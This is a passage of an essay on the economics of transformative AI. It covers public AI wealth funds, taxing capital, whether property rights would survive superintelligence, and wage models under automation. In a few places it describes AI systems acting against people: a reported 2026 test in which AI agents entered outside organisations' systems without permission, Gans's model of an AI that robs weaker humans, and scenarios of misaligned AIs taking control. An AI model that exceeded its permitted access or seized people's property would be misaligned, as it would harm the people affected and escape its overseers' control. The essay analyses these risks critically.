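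An older plan from the left, People's Policy Project's *Social Wealth Fund for America*, starts from the observation that wealth produces more wealth. The government would gradually buy stocks, bonds and property for a fund, and every American would own one share in it, which they could not sell. Matt Bruenig, who wrote the plan, also wanted citizens to use the fund's holdings to influence company boards, according to The Intercept (2018).

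Sanders's bill, introduced in June 2026, would move much faster. AP's *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership of AI* (2026) describes a one-time tax of 50% on the stock of large AI companies, payable in shares. Sanders expects the resulting fund to be worth about $7 trillion. Paying out 5% of that each year would come to $350 billion, or slightly more than $1,000 per American. A seven-person commission would vote the shares and could block decisions it thought harmful.

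Under Bernie Sanders's proposed AI tax, companies would issue new shares to the government, so the tax would not take cash from them. *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (Reason, 2026; the payment is in fact yearly) objects that the bill would probably reduce the value of the companies it relies on. New companies would owe the same tax once they grew large enough, so founders and investors would know from the start that they stood to lose half their stake.

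The bill also lets the government claim part of any later share issue, which keeps its stake at half. The stake would still shrink if the government sold shares to pay citizens, and it might have to, because AI companies that reinvest all their profits pay no dividends. A fund that sold 5% of its remaining shares every year would sell half its original holding in about 14 years. The payments could still grow if share prices rose fast enough. The commission could also use its votes to demand dividends, though this would slow the companies' growth somewhat.

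Alaska set up a public fund for oil money in 1976 and has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982. The 2023 payment was $1,312 per resident, according to Fortune (2024), or little more than 1% of each resident's share of the fund. The amount varies from year to year as the state government draws on the fund for its own budget. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' AI Wealth Fund Bill Shows That He Doesn't Understand AI* (2026) counts this against the model. Alaskans have collectively owned the fund for half a century, but it has not given them a fixed income.

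The federal government promises even less. It took a stake of nearly 10% in the chipmaker Intel in 2025, and *US government could take a stake in OpenAI* (Thubron, 2026) reports early talks about AI companies handing over shares too. By July, the talks concerned a 5% stake in OpenAI, according to Mint's *U.S. Govt May Get 5% Stake In OpenAI*. But the government keeps the income from its existing shares, and an analysis in Fortune (2026) found no rule that would direct income from AI shares to people harmed by AI. Critics also point out that the government would be regulating companies whose profits it shared.

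Full automation would weaken two familiar objections to common ownership. One is that people work less if they cannot keep the proceeds, but robots would work without that incentive. The other is that no central planner can know what thousands of separate businesses know. Trammell and Patel reply in a footnote that a state could own all the capital and still let AI entrepreneurs compete, each following prices in its own market. thezvi doubts that this arrangement would leave everything else unchanged, because the robots might work as hard as before but towards different ends. The objection about power also remains, since how well a public fund serves the public depends on the government that controls it. Reason gives the example of Russia, where the president is draining the national wealth fund to pay for a war.

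### What would it cost to support everybody?

Paying $20,000 a year to each of the world's 8.2 billion people would cost about $164 trillion. No tax could fund that today, because it is 140% of world output, which was roughly $117 trillion in 2025 at market exchange rates.

If the population stays the same, the cost falls to about 18% of total output after output has doubled three times, and to 0.14% after ten doublings. Governments in rich countries already collect around a third of national output in tax. Ten doublings would take more than two centuries at 3% growth a year, but fifteen years in Hanson's early model of an economy with machine workers, where output doubles about every eighteen months.

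The calculation assumes that $20,000 will still buy what it buys now, which is reasonable for manufactured goods. But if land prices rose in step with the whole economy, the payment would buy about a thousandth as much land after the economy had doubled ten times. A payment set as a fixed fraction of output would keep up with land prices, but the burden on those who paid it would never shrink.

None of this shows that anyone would pay, or that a state would go on serving people it no longer needed. Present-day foreign aid is a fair comparison, because its recipients have little hold over the givers. Donor governments gave 0.33% of their combined national income in 2024. That is more than twice the 0.14% needed here, so donors do give such amounts. But it is less than half of the 0.7% target that the United Nations set in 1970, and poor people have gone without the difference for more than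 fifty years, although rich countries could easily have afforded it. thezvi describes payments to people who have lost all leverage as charity, whether they come from a state or a private donor.

Most current proposals also stop at national borders. The Sanders fund, for example, would pay only Americans. Poor countries have tended to catch up by importing machines for their underused workers to operate. Trammell and Patel expect this to stop working once workers add nothing to production. Payments between countries would then be more valuable, though Trammell and Patel consider the hope of getting them even more utopian than the rest.

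### Can a state tax capital that can leave?

People care much more about where they live than about where their money is. Trammell and Patel imagine an investor with equal amounts of capital in two countries, one of which raises its tax. The investor leaves the old machines where they are and puts all new investment in the other country. If capital earns 5% a year, the low-tax country will have twice as much capital as the other after most of a decade. If capital earns 100%, this takes less than a year.

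Automation would also make moving easier because a factory that needs no skilled workers can go almost anywhere, perhaps even into international waters or space. Based on past cases, thezvi's rule of thumb is that the rich complain about high income taxes but mostly stay, whereas wealth taxes make them leave with their capital.

A low-tax region could overtake the rest of the world economically even if no capital moved. Using the earlier figures, suppose that 95% of the world's capital is in countries that tax a quarter of its returns, so it grows at 13% a year. The other 5% is untaxed and grows at 18%. The untaxed region has the larger economy after 59 years. If the tax takes only 1% of returns, overtaking takes almost 1,500 years.

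Competition between states therefore threatens taxes that limit inequality much more than it threatens taxes that keep people fed. A worldwide basic income costing 0.14% of output would barely slow growth, and moving a factory to avoid the tax that funds it might cost more than paying the tax. Owners would have more reason to avoid a tax high enough to stop the largest fortunes from outgrowing the rest.

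Land cannot be moved abroad to avoid a tax, and taxing it does not reduce the supply. Trammell and Patel object that land and other natural resources earn only about 5% of world income, far too little to hold down inequality. But 5% would be enough for everyone to live on in a much larger economy. After world output had doubled five times, giving everyone $20,000 a year would cost 4.4% of it. In Korinek's model with a fixed stock of land, humans survive if they own the land and collect the rent. A land tax paid out to everyone would give them that rent even if machines owned the land. People in countries with little land or few minerals would benefit only if other countries shared their revenue.

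Owning shares is another way around the problem. Trammell and Ho point out that a public fund receives dividends from a company wherever the company does business or moves. A fund can also buy shares abroad without needing foreign governments to change their taxes. Norway's fund holds about 1.5% of the world's listed shares on behalf of fewer than six million people. This approach works only for companies that are willing to sell shares to the public or that a government can compel to do so.

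Countries have cooperated on tax when a powerful state insisted. In 2010 the United States passed a law threatening foreign banks with a 30% tax on their payments from America unless they reported their American customers, and Trammell and Patel credit it with ending Swiss bank secrecy. More than a hundred countries now automatically exchange information about each other's account holders, though the United States has not joined that system. The EU Tax Observatory estimated in its *Global Tax Evasion Report 2024* that offshore evasion by individuals had fallen by about two-thirds in less than ten years.

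Cooperation on company taxes has held less well. In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed that large multinationals should pay at least 15% tax on their profits, wherever they booked them. The United States never put the agreement into law, and in January 2026 it secured a deal that exempts American multinationals from its main parts. The United States, which has the most valuable companies, had the least to gain from the rule and was too important for the other countries to punish.

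Trammell and Patel expect that problem to get worse. Tax havens are small today because an economy needs people, so larger countries can sanction them with little harm to themselves. If capital alone drove growth, the place with the lowest taxes might outgrow all the countries that wanted to sanction it, and might threaten them militarily. Trammell and Patel hope AI would make it easier to monitor agreements and make binding promises, but call that hope tenuous.

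Firms might also fight the tax at home. A firm that pays $10 billion a year in tax would gain by spending $9 billion a year to get rid of it, and an AI-run firm might be very good at persuading voters and officials. People who lived entirely on the payments would have little money for lobbying, but they would have every reason to vote on that issue alone. A public shareholder with enough votes could forbid a company to spend money on politics, but the company might then lose ground to rivals that the public did not own.

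## The case that property rights would not last

Taxes, dividends and contracts all depend on someone being able to enforce them. A deed to a house is usually an entry in a government register. It keeps strangers out because a court will recognise the entry and the police will act on the court's order. A share in a company works similarly. Some critics think superintelligence would make this enforcement fail. If they are right, it hardly matters how fast human savings grow or who pays which tax.

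### What has to be true before anyone can own a galaxy

In January 2026 thezvi went through the essay in which Trammell and Patel predict extreme inequality among human owners, and listed what their conclusion requires. Some of the conditions are in the essay itself, such as robots that can replace all human labour. Four others, in his view, are there without Trammell and Patel mentioning them:

- the universe goes on supporting human life;
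- humans go on holding most of the capital;
- they still control their investments and choose sensibly, although machines far outthink them;
- everybody respects private property indefinitely, however much one person owns.

The proposal to tax capital also needs a human government that can make owners pay. thezvi agrees that inequality would grow without limit if all the conditions held, but he does not believe they would. He also sees a tension in Trammell and Patel's essay, which assumes that property is secure and then recommends heavy taxes on wealth. He regards such taxes as the nice way of not respecting property.

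Others thezvi quotes are blunter. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligence for more than twenty years, compares a legal title to an index card that someone waves at the sea, with "I OWN YOU" written on it in crayon. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, says that property has not historically survived changes this large. Kulveit mocks two levels of "cope". People at the lower level believe their work will always be valuable. People at the higher level think that is naive, but believe their shares in AI companies will always be valuable.

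A long list of assumptions does not necessarily make a conclusion unlikely. If each of these five conditions has an 80% chance of holding and they are independent, the chance that all five hold is about a third. But they are not independent, because a government strong enough to tax companies run by superintelligent AIs could probably also enforce property deeds. The chance that all five hold could therefore be much closer to 80%. Critics therefore need to explain how property rights would fail, and several of them try to.

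A reply to *On owning galaxies* argues that property could survive, though other outcomes are possible. If AIs are misaligned, nobody gets anything. If they are devoted to the good of humanity, they may redistribute everything. But companies today train AIs to follow a written specification, and AIs that kept following one might leave existing property alone. In that case, whoever writes the specification would have more say than shareholders over who owns what.

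### A state that no longer needs its people

Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments look after their citizens largely because they need them. Citizens pay taxes, staff government offices and serve in the army. A government that wants skilled workers has a reason to build schools, and one that wants motivated soldiers has a reason to give them political rights. Even a dictator needs people to run the secret police, and has to worry that they will refuse an order or join a coup.

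AI could end the government's dependence on its people. Taxes on profits from machines could replace taxes on wages. If machines also did the policing and the fighting, the government would not need soldiers who might refuse to fire on a crowd, and better surveillance might let it stop protests before they started. AIs might draft and interpret laws that people could not use without help from another AI. People might still vote, but the government could ignore the result without risking a strike or a mutiny.

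Taxes and public funds may not be enough to keep people safe. Kulveit and colleagues point out that when a state pays for everybody's living, it gains economic power over its citizens while they lose theirs over it. Redistribution makes people depend on the state instead of the economy, and states face competitive pressure too. Countries that keep humans in charge of their armies and economic planning may fall behind countries that do not.

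*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) makes a similar argument about companies as well as states. It argues that powerful organisations care about ordinary people because people bring in taxes or profits and can threaten the organisations' hold on power, by voting or otherwise. AI that replaces labour would remove the return on investing in people. Drago and Laine use the example of teachers. A government that gains nothing from educated workers has much less reason to fund schools, so parents' preference for human teachers may not protect teachers' jobs in the way many expect.

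That argument is stronger for a dictatorship than for a democracy. An elected government that closed the schools would lose the next election, even if schools had become a poor investment. The argument therefore applies to a democracy only if elections stop mattering. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the economist Carvalho (2025) treats a breakdown of democratic institutions as a tail risk, an improbable but very bad outcome. He also thinks AI might bring abundance and unprecedented freedom.

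People might see the danger coming and entrench their rights while they still had leverage. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that this would work, because companies that profit from replacing people would use those profits to influence politics and public opinion. Their scenario assumes that AI advances without interruption while people lose power. *Why do we need social singularity?* attributes this assumption to gradual scenarios generally. If a crash or a war interrupted the process halfway, governments might need their people again.

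### Do oil-rich states neglect their people?

Some states already get much of their money without their citizens' help. Political scientists call them rentier states because they live on rent from oil or minerals. According to Drago and Laine, oil provides about 30% of government revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia, and mining provides about a third in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. In the rich countries of the OECD, by comparison, taxes on companies made up 11.5% of revenue on average in 2022. Drago and Laine suggest watching whether rich countries' budgets come to look like those of the resource states, as a sign that the curse is taking hold.

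A country's dependence on natural resources is a poor guide by itself to how its people fare. Norway and Congo depend on natural resources to about the same degree, yet Norwegians are among the best-protected people in the world, while nearly three quarters of Congolese live on less than $2.15 a day. Norway was already a stable democracy with a competent tax office when it found oil in 1969. It also still collects most of its revenue from other sources, so nobody knows what would happen if that other revenue disappeared.

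Drago and Laine also quote a comparison of two dictatorships by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Between 1995 and 2014, Oman and Equatorial Guinea each earned slightly over $8,000 per person from natural resources. Oman's sultan built up public services, and deaths among young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, the president's circle kept the money, and infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog think that rulers provide welfare when they see a threat to their own survival, and the sultan came to power in 1970 during an armed rebellion. If that threat explains why he built up public services, a government whose machines could put down any rebellion would have less reason to provide for its people.

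The wider evidence is disputed. Ross (2013), in *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, reports robust evidence that oil makes authoritarian governments last longer and increases some kinds of corruption. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, object that such findings come mostly from comparing countries, which may differ in many ways besides oil. They followed individual countries over up to two centuries and found no tendency for oil to harm democracy. Andersen and Ross reply that the harm appears from the 1970s on, when governments took control of oil revenue that foreign companies had largely kept.

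Even if Ross is right, his evidence mainly shows that oil keeps dictators in power. It is much weaker evidence that a revenue windfall would turn an established democracy into a dictatorship. That is somewhat reassuring for people in rich democracies, but not for the billions who live elsewhere. The comparison with oil may also understate the danger. Oil runs out, so governments have some reason to prepare for the day when they will need taxpayers again. An oil state also still needs human engineers, officials and soldiers, whereas a state run by AI would need none of them.

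### Would rich owners be any safer?

Borretti, in *No-One Escapes the Permanent Underclass*, thinks shareholders would lose their leverage along with workers, and that the many people who expect only workers to lose it are fooling themselves. He pictures a pyramid in which machines do all the work at the base, the state holds the weapons at the top, and a very thin layer of company owners sits between them. The owners no longer manage anything, and neither the machines nor the state needs them.

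In one scenario, a war breaks out and the government wants the factories. When the owners sue, the government arrests them and changes the ownership entries in a database. By the next morning, generals and members of Congress are on the board of the missile company. The AI that runs the company is aligned, so it goes back to building missiles under the new board.

States that respect property have usually done better than states that confiscate it, because people work and invest less when they expect to lose the proceeds. Borretti argues that obedient machines would remove this penalty, since they work just as hard for a new owner. The more obedient humans keep AIs, the less a government loses by seizing them from their owners. Borretti's point also weakens Assadi's argument that AIs would leave human property alone for fear of weakening their own property rights, because that argument assumes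 AIs with savings to protect, and the machines Borretti describes own nothing.

Wealth gives little protection to people who have no power of their own, as the Saudi government showed in 2017. In what it called a campaign against corruption, it held princes and businessmen in a luxury hotel in Riyadh, and later claimed to have recovered more than $100 billion from them. In the United States, by contrast, President Truman seized the country's steel mills in 1952, during the Korean War, but gave them back two months later when the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to take them.

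The owners won, even though Truman and not the court commanded the army, because he and the officials under him accepted that a court could overrule him. In Borretti's story the AIs obey whoever controls the government, but their designers could instead make them refuse orders that a court had declared illegal. Owners' safety would then depend on that design decision and on governments leaving it in place during a war. *Against the Permanent Underclass* likewise raises the question of how capital owners would secure the ruling position they would need to protect their property.

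Borretti does not expect politicians and generals to keep their power either. Humans need sleep and take hours to absorb information that an AI takes in immediately. In a conflict between states, the side that leaves more decisions to machines has the advantage, so states delegate more and more until the people nominally in charge are choosing from options that AIs wrote for them.

### An economy without any law

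Economists usually begin with owners who trade. Gans (2018), in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, begins instead with a "jungle economy", in which anyone can take everything from anyone weaker. He rates the strength of humans from 0 for the weakest to 1 for the strongest. An AI that wants to make paperclips starts with no strength and can buy more. It chooses the strength y that maximises

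W(y) − c(y),

where W(y) is the combined wealth of everyone weaker than y, and c(y) is the cost of becoming that strong. The AI keeps going as long as the next person's wealth is worth more than the extra strength it takes to rob them.

Suppose, for illustration, that everybody owns the same amount and that total wealth is 1, so W(y) = y. If strength costs y², the AI stops at y = 0.5. It robs the weaker half of humanity and leaves the stronger half alone. If strength costs only 0.4y², it robs everybody. The AI's goal is the same in both cases, and only the price of power differs. In the jungle, people are as safe as they are expensive to overpower, and the weakest lose their property long before the strongest do. (The model rules out alliances, which would make the weak harder to rob, and it assumes that robbery destroys nothing.)

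Gans then gives a reason why the AI might not buy any power. He supposes an AI can improve itself only by building specialist AIs, so to become powerful it must build one whose goal is power. The specialist would be stronger than its maker and would have its own uses for everything its maker owned. The paperclip AI would face the same control problem that humans face with AI, and it would end up with no paperclips. It therefore does not build the specialist and trades for metal instead.

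Even if the paperclip AI never stole anything, it could make humans worse off, because a rich buyer can push the price of land or energy beyond what other people can afford. Gans's conclusion that it could not is therefore too strong. The AI's restraint depends on its being unable to pass its goals on to what it builds. Gans acknowledges that the danger returns if an AI can grow more powerful while keeping the same goals, and he does not claim to know whether it can. Humans might also build the power-seeking specialist for an army, if they wrongly believed that they could control it.

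During tests in 2026, AI agents entered outside organisations' computer systems without permission. This shows that current training does not reliably stop AIs from intruding on other people's property when they are pursuing a task, though AIs with property of their own to lose might behave differently.

### Losing property by lawful means

Nobody has to break the law to take somebody's land if they can change the tax on it. Suppose a plot would bring in $10,000 a year in rent and the interest rate is 5%. Without a tax the plot sells for $200,000. If the government taxes land at a fraction t of its price each year, the price falls to

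10,000/(0.05 + t).

At a tax rate of 45% the plot is worth only $20,000, and the owner owes $9,000 a year. The owner still holds the deed, but nine tenths of the value has gone to the government. A retired person who lives on the plot and collects no rent has to find the $9,000 elsewhere or sell for very little. If AIs then bid the rent up twentyfold, the tax bill also rises twentyfold.

This is the same land tax that could support everyone in a rich automated economy. A person with an average plot gets their tax back if the government pays the revenue out equally, but loses the land if the government spends the revenue on data centres. A tax on energy would work the same way. So if humans lost control of the legislature, they could lose everything even while property law stayed intact.

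The institution of property can stay strong while many owners lose what they have, as happened in Bengal under the British. In 1793 the East India Company fixed the tax that each landlord owed, and it auctioned the estates of those who had not paid by sunset on the due date. Within about twenty years, a large part of the land had been sold, mostly to other Indians.

Between 1604 and 1914, English landowners used Parliament to pass more than 5,200 enclosure acts, which turned about a fifth of England from open fields and commons into separate private holdings. Villagers who could prove a legal right to graze animals on the common usually got a plot or some money, but they also had to pay towards the surveying and fencing, and many sold their land. Those who had used the common only by custom got nothing. Few villagers could vote, and Parliament consisted largely of landowners.

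Historians disagree about how much harm enclosure did. J. M. Neeson argues in *Commoners* (1993) that common land had given many villagers some independence, and that they became wage labourers when they lost the land. Other historians emphasise that enclosed farms often produced more food, helping to feed the growing industrial towns. Both may be true, since the gains went partly to other people and partly to later generations. But villagers who lost their commons could still sell their labour, and people whose labour was worthless would not have that to fall back on.

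### What happened to weaker owners in the past

Assadi thinks that weaker groups have historically kept more than these critics suppose. The British did not confiscate all property in India, where some royal houses kept their lands until 1948, and even the Mongols and the Spanish conquistadors left the people they conquered with something. He argues that when a stronger group did take nearly everything, it was often acting against its own interests.

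Assadi's main example is the Cherokee. Under President Jefferson's policy, the American government encouraged them to take up modern farming so that they would need less land and could give up the rest without suffering. Many Cherokee did so, but President Jackson's government then took their land and sent them west. Assadi blames racist ideology and a government with too few police to keep white settlers out. He adds that breaking the treaties also hurt Americans, because other tribes stopped trusting their offers and wars with those tribes got worse.

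The Cherokee had done almost everything that Assadi's argument recommends. They had dealt with the Americans for generations, signed treaties and written a constitution. In 1832 the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force on their territory. The federal government did not enforce the ruling, and in 1838 the army marched them out. Perhaps a quarter of them died. The historian Claudio Saunt shows in *Unworthy Republic* (2020) how planters and investors profited from the land of the nations that the government expelled. The cost of seizing land deters people only if it falls on those who make the decision. Even if the removals were bad for the United States as a whole, the people who pushed for them did well, and others paid for the later wars.

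Tasmania is the only case in which Assadi thinks seizing everything may have been clearly rational. Settlers arrived around 1800, killed many of the inhabitants in a short war and sent the survivors to a penal colony. He says negotiation was impossible because the Tasmanians had no authorities to negotiate with, but this is doubtful, because the colonial government's agent, George Augustus Robinson, persuaded most of the survivors to leave their land in the early 1830s. In 1846 some of the exiles petitioned Queen Victoria, saying they had given up their country under an agreement and had kept their side of it.

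| Owners | Did they share a legal system with the stronger party? | How sudden was the contact? | What did the stronger party want from them? | What did they keep? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indian princes and landlords | Partly | British merchants traded for about 150 years before ruling | Tax collection and help in keeping order | Much of their land, though many Bengal landlords lost theirs at auction |
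| English commoners | Yes | They already lived in the same society | Land and wage labour | Some compensation for legal rights, none for custom |
| Cherokee | Partly, through treaties and American courts | Gradual | Land | Almost none of their land in the east |
| Tasmanians | No | Sudden | Land for sheep | Almost nothing |

Assadi concludes that AIs are most likely to rob humans if a separate and very powerful society of AIs meets human society suddenly, and less likely to if many kinds of AI develop gradually inside mixed organisations. The Tasmanian case fits this conclusion well, but the Cherokee case does not. Sharing a legal system also helped less than he hopes. The commoners lived under the same law as the people who enclosed their fields, but had almost no say in making it.

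Usefulness to the powerful fits the cases better. The British needed Indian princes and landlords to govern a huge population cheaply, whereas settlers in Georgia and Tasmania wanted land without the people on it. The commoners, who were useful as workers, lost their land but kept a living. But four cases chosen for the sake of argument cannot prove a rule, and some owners today, such as young children and people with severe disabilities, keep their property without being useful in this sense. They have relatives and fellow citizens who care about them and make the law.

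Assadi himself observes that conquerors have tended to take more when the gap in sophistication was larger. The gap between humans and superintelligent AIs would be larger than any in the table, and humans would have no work to offer the AIs. If neither usefulness nor gradual contact protected humans, their remaining protections would be a say in making the law and AIs that obey it.

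## Can human work still earn a living?

Critics who expect humans to lose their property usually assume that a superintelligence would have no use for human work. Thompson's zinc models instead assume that people go on producing something the AI wants. Economists who share that assumption can appeal to comparative advantage, a theorem about trade from Ricardo's time that does not require humans to be better than machines at anything.

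### What comparative advantage guarantees

Suppose an hour of an AI's time produces either 100 reports or 10 meals, and an hour of a human's time produces either 1 report or 1 meal. The AI is better at both jobs, but it gives up ten reports for every meal it cooks, while the human gives up only one. If meals sell for five reports each, the human can earn five reports by cooking for an hour instead of writing one, and the AI gets a meal for five reports instead of ten. Any price between one report and ten leaves both better off. The human has a comparative advantage in cooking, and would keep it even if the AI became a million times faster at both jobs.

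But the human also needs food and somewhere to live. Suppose the land and energy that keep a person alive for an hour could run the AI for an hour instead. The AI would use them to produce 10 meals, so their owner can charge 10 meals for them. A human who earns 1 meal an hour gains by trading but can't pay for the land and energy needed to live through that hour. The theorem guarantees gains from trade, but it assumes that people stay alive whether or not they trade, so it doesn't show that they will earn enough to live on.

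Land that feeds people could instead run machines. The world has about 0.2 hectares of cropland per person. A solar farm on that much land would generate roughly 20 kilowatts, averaged over the year, which is enough for at least ten of today's most powerful AI chips.

The textbook example also assumes that trading takes no time or effort. In *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, Steve Newman complains that the idea rests on simplifying assumptions that break down far from the situations it was made for. The assumption about trading could be one of them. In the example, buying a meal saves the AI at most the time it needs to write ten reports, which is six minutes. If ordering, checking and paying for the meal takes longer than that, the AI will cook for itself. For an AI a thousand times faster at both cooking and writing reports, the limit is about a third of a second.

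### Could a shortage of computing power keep wages up?

In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, the economics blogger Noah Smith (2024) accepts that AI may become better than people at everything, but still thinks most people could have well-paid jobs. A venture capitalist who types faster than any secretary still hires one, because typing would take time away from making deals. AI is limited in a similar way because it runs on computing power, which human workers don't need and which will always be finite.

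In Smith's main example, a unit of computing power could do $1,000 worth of a doctor's work in an hour, compared with $200 for a human doctor, but it could also do $2,000 worth of electrical engineering. Using it for medicine would waste $1,000, so the human doctor does that work instead. Smith argues that this would hold even if AI became cheaper, because more AI makes society richer, a richer society wants more from AI, and the value lost by using AI for less valuable work therefore keeps rising. Smith predicts that in a country with an income of $10 million per person, people would happily pay $300 for a haircut.

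This works while engineering can absorb all the available computing power. As data centres multiply, each extra unit does less valuable engineering, and once it would earn less than $1,000 there, somebody will move it to the clinic. The human doctor does a fifth as much, so can charge at most a fifth of what the computing power costs. Smith is right that the wage never reaches zero, because computing power never becomes free. But the wage can't stay above the cost of getting a machine to do the same work, and comparative advantage doesn't stop that cost from falling.

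Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates that the price of a given level of AI performance has fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023, even as demand for AI boomed. The estimate is based on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill. But Epoch AI also estimates that the memory shipped through 2027 could run only 33 to 171 million agents at once using the most advanced models. An agent that never stops works about four times the hours of a full-time employee, so even the higher figure is equivalent to roughly 700 million workers, compared with more than 3.5 billion human workers. There may not be enough of the best AI to replace everybody for some years, although efficient open models would allow billions of agents.

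Smith acknowledges that a limit on computing power protects people only if nobody can relax it by using up something people need. AI owners might, for example, bid up the price of energy until others could not afford food. He doubts this will happen, partly because chips are so hard to make. The cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years, while energy prices have hardly changed, so something other than energy must be holding production back. When he republished the essay in 2026, he said it could be read as a case for laws that stop data centres from taking the land and energy that people need, so his optimism about wages depends partly on governments passing such laws.

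### Wages measured in land

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky replies to people who think AIs would leave Earth alone because the solar system is so large. An AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would lose only about 4.5 parts in ten billion of its energy by leaving a gap for sunlight to reach Earth. Yudkowsky compares this to asking Bernard Arnault for $77 of his $170 billion, which Arnault could easily spare but would refuse to give.

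Humans might offer to pay for the sunlight with their work. Yudkowsky answers that they could afford it only if they made more with $77 of sunlight than a superintelligence could, judged by what superintelligences want, and it would be odd if they did. (Somebody who owns a field, and keeps it, already has the sunlight that falls on it.)

Matthew Barnett, who expects AIs to acquire most wealth peacefully, makes the argument with a standard formula. Output in Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, is

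Y = A·L^a·K^b·T^c, with a + b + c = 1,

where A is technology, L is labour, K is capital such as factories and roads, and T is land, which nobody can make more of. As in Hanson's model, AIs that can do any job count as extra labour.

Suppose the exponents on labour, capital and land are 0.6, 0.35 and 0.05. If AIs multiply the labour supply by ten and nothing else changes, wages fall by 60%. If capital then grows tenfold too, wages recover to 11% below where they started. They don't recover completely because everyone is sharing the same land. Even if labour and capital both grow a thousandfold, wages are only 29% lower, and fairly modest progress in technology would make up for that.

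Barnett therefore thinks wages could hold up or rise for many years, but he expects them to fall eventually because innovation must run into physical limits. Productivity growth of just 1% a year would multiply productivity by about 10^129 in 30,000 years, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once innovation stops, wages would fall towards the cost of having an AI do the same work, as in Korinek's model with a fixed stock of land. Barnett puts the chance that wages fall below human subsistence at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100.

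Those odds look high if they depend on innovation running out. The same formula contains a faster route, however, which Barnett touches on when he imagines AIs making land too expensive for growing food. Dividing the wage by the rent of a unit of land gives

(a/c) · (T/L).

Technology and capital don't affect how much land an hour's wage can rent. If the labour supply grows a thousandfold, that amount falls to a thousandth of what it was, however much people invent in the meantime. A way of growing food on far less land would help.

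Barnett's forecast is only about wages, and people may have other income, so it doesn't imply that they will go hungry. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect most people to end up much better off even as wages collapse. They published it on the website of Barnett's company, Mechanize, which has an interest in automating jobs.

### An exam question about free labour

In 2013 the economist Bryan Caplan asked his doctoral students to suppose that researchers patent an AI that is a perfect substitute for human labour and costs nothing to reproduce. The students had to explain what happens to human welfare before and after the patent expires. Caplan posted his own answer on Econlib (2013).

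While the patent lasts, its owner restricts supply to keep the price up, so wages fall but not to zero. Output per human rises because the AIs produce and only humans consume, and anyone who owns a house or stock benefits. After the patent expires, wages fall to zero and output soars, with all of it going to owners of land and capital. Humans who have only their labour to sell will starve unless charity or taxes support them. Caplan concluded that human welfare rises overall, though one reader pointed out that the people who starve don't benefit.

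Other readers disputed the set-up. They argued that an AI that really replaced a worker would have to choose and pay for its own supplies, so AIs would soon trade with each other and have no reason to supply humans who offered nothing in return. Humans would then have a reason to work for one another, so their wages would not be zero. Another reader imagined people without capital forming their own economy and liked the idea because everyone would get to live.

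The second economy can feed people who own its fields, but not people who have to rent them. People fed themselves before there were any AIs, but they had land to farm. If labour costs nothing, the rent on a field rises to the value of everything machines could grow there, so a tenant who farmed it by hand would owe at least the whole crop.

### How much depends on the last few tasks?

Caplan assumed a perfect substitute from the start. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, examine the transition to that point. They divide all work into very small tasks that vary in how much computing power a machine needs to do them. As computing improves, machines can do more of these tasks, starting with those that need the least.

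The tasks are complements, so an abundance of one doesn't make up for a shortage of another. As long as workers are scarce in the tasks that only people can do, their wages are high, and building more machines raises those wages further. But automation pushes workers into the tasks not yet automated. If automation spreads to new tasks faster than machines are built, some people end up doing tasks that machines also do, and everyone's wage falls to what a machine earns.

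| Scenario | What machines take over | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining human tasks each year, for ever | They rise roughly in step with output, which grows about 2% a year |
| Full automation in 20 years | Everything | They rise slightly, then collapse before the last task goes |
| Full automation in five years | Everything | They collapse after about three years |
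| A burst of automation | Many tasks at once, then the rest ever more slowly | They collapse, then recover from about the ninth year |

With the paper's parameters, the "collapse" is a fall in wages of nearly two thirds, from about 1.4 units to 0.5. That would be a disaster for most families, but an American on average pay could survive on a third of it. Scarce materials lower wages further. When Korinek and Suh add minerals that earn a tenth of all income and cannot be reproduced, wages peak after about ten years and drop to the machine's level after 25, even though people never run out of tasks. Wages then keep falling towards the minimum return that investors will accept, about an eighth of where they started if the other parameters stay the same. Automated research has the opposite effect, because new technology raises wages along with everything else. Their paper does not combine the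 two effects, so it doesn't show which is larger.

Governments could slow automation or reserve some jobs for humans, such as priest or judge. In the model, this keeps wages growing, but society eventually gives up almost all the output it could have had.

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) considers the end point of automation, where machines can do every job given enough computing power. It distinguishes "bottleneck" work, which the economy needs to keep growing, from "supplementary" work, which it can grow without. Growing food and producing energy are probably bottlenecks, while hospitality and the arts may be supplementary.

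Comparative advantage might seem to imply that people would specialise in some of the bottlenecks. Suppose they kept energy production to themselves. The number of people is limited, so the supply of energy would be too, while everything else grew. Its price would climb until automating it was worthwhile. All bottleneck work ends up automated in this way, and a person is then worth the computing power they save:

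wage = A · C,

where A is the output that one unit of computing power produces and C is the number of units needed to do that person's work. Neither grows along with the economy. Restrepo cites estimates that a brain does at most 10^18 operations a second and that all computers together might one day do 10^54. On those figures, labour would receive less than one part in 10^25 of all income. The wage itself stays positive, and on average it is higher than before AI.

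Restrepo also thinks machines may never take over much of today's work because, in Fortune's (2026) summary, most of it isn't important enough to be worth replacing. In the model, people keep such work because it pays too little to justify using a computer instead.

Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, point out that Restrepo compares full automation with none, whereas today's workers already benefit from a great deal of machinery. Moving from partial to full automation could still make these workers worse off, and wages have tended to fall when machines took over the tasks workers were most expert at. The discussants also note that Restrepo's results assume no bottleneck in materials, space or energy. If the model included a fixed stock of land, A would shrink as computing grew, lowering the wage.

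### Would people pay for a human as such?

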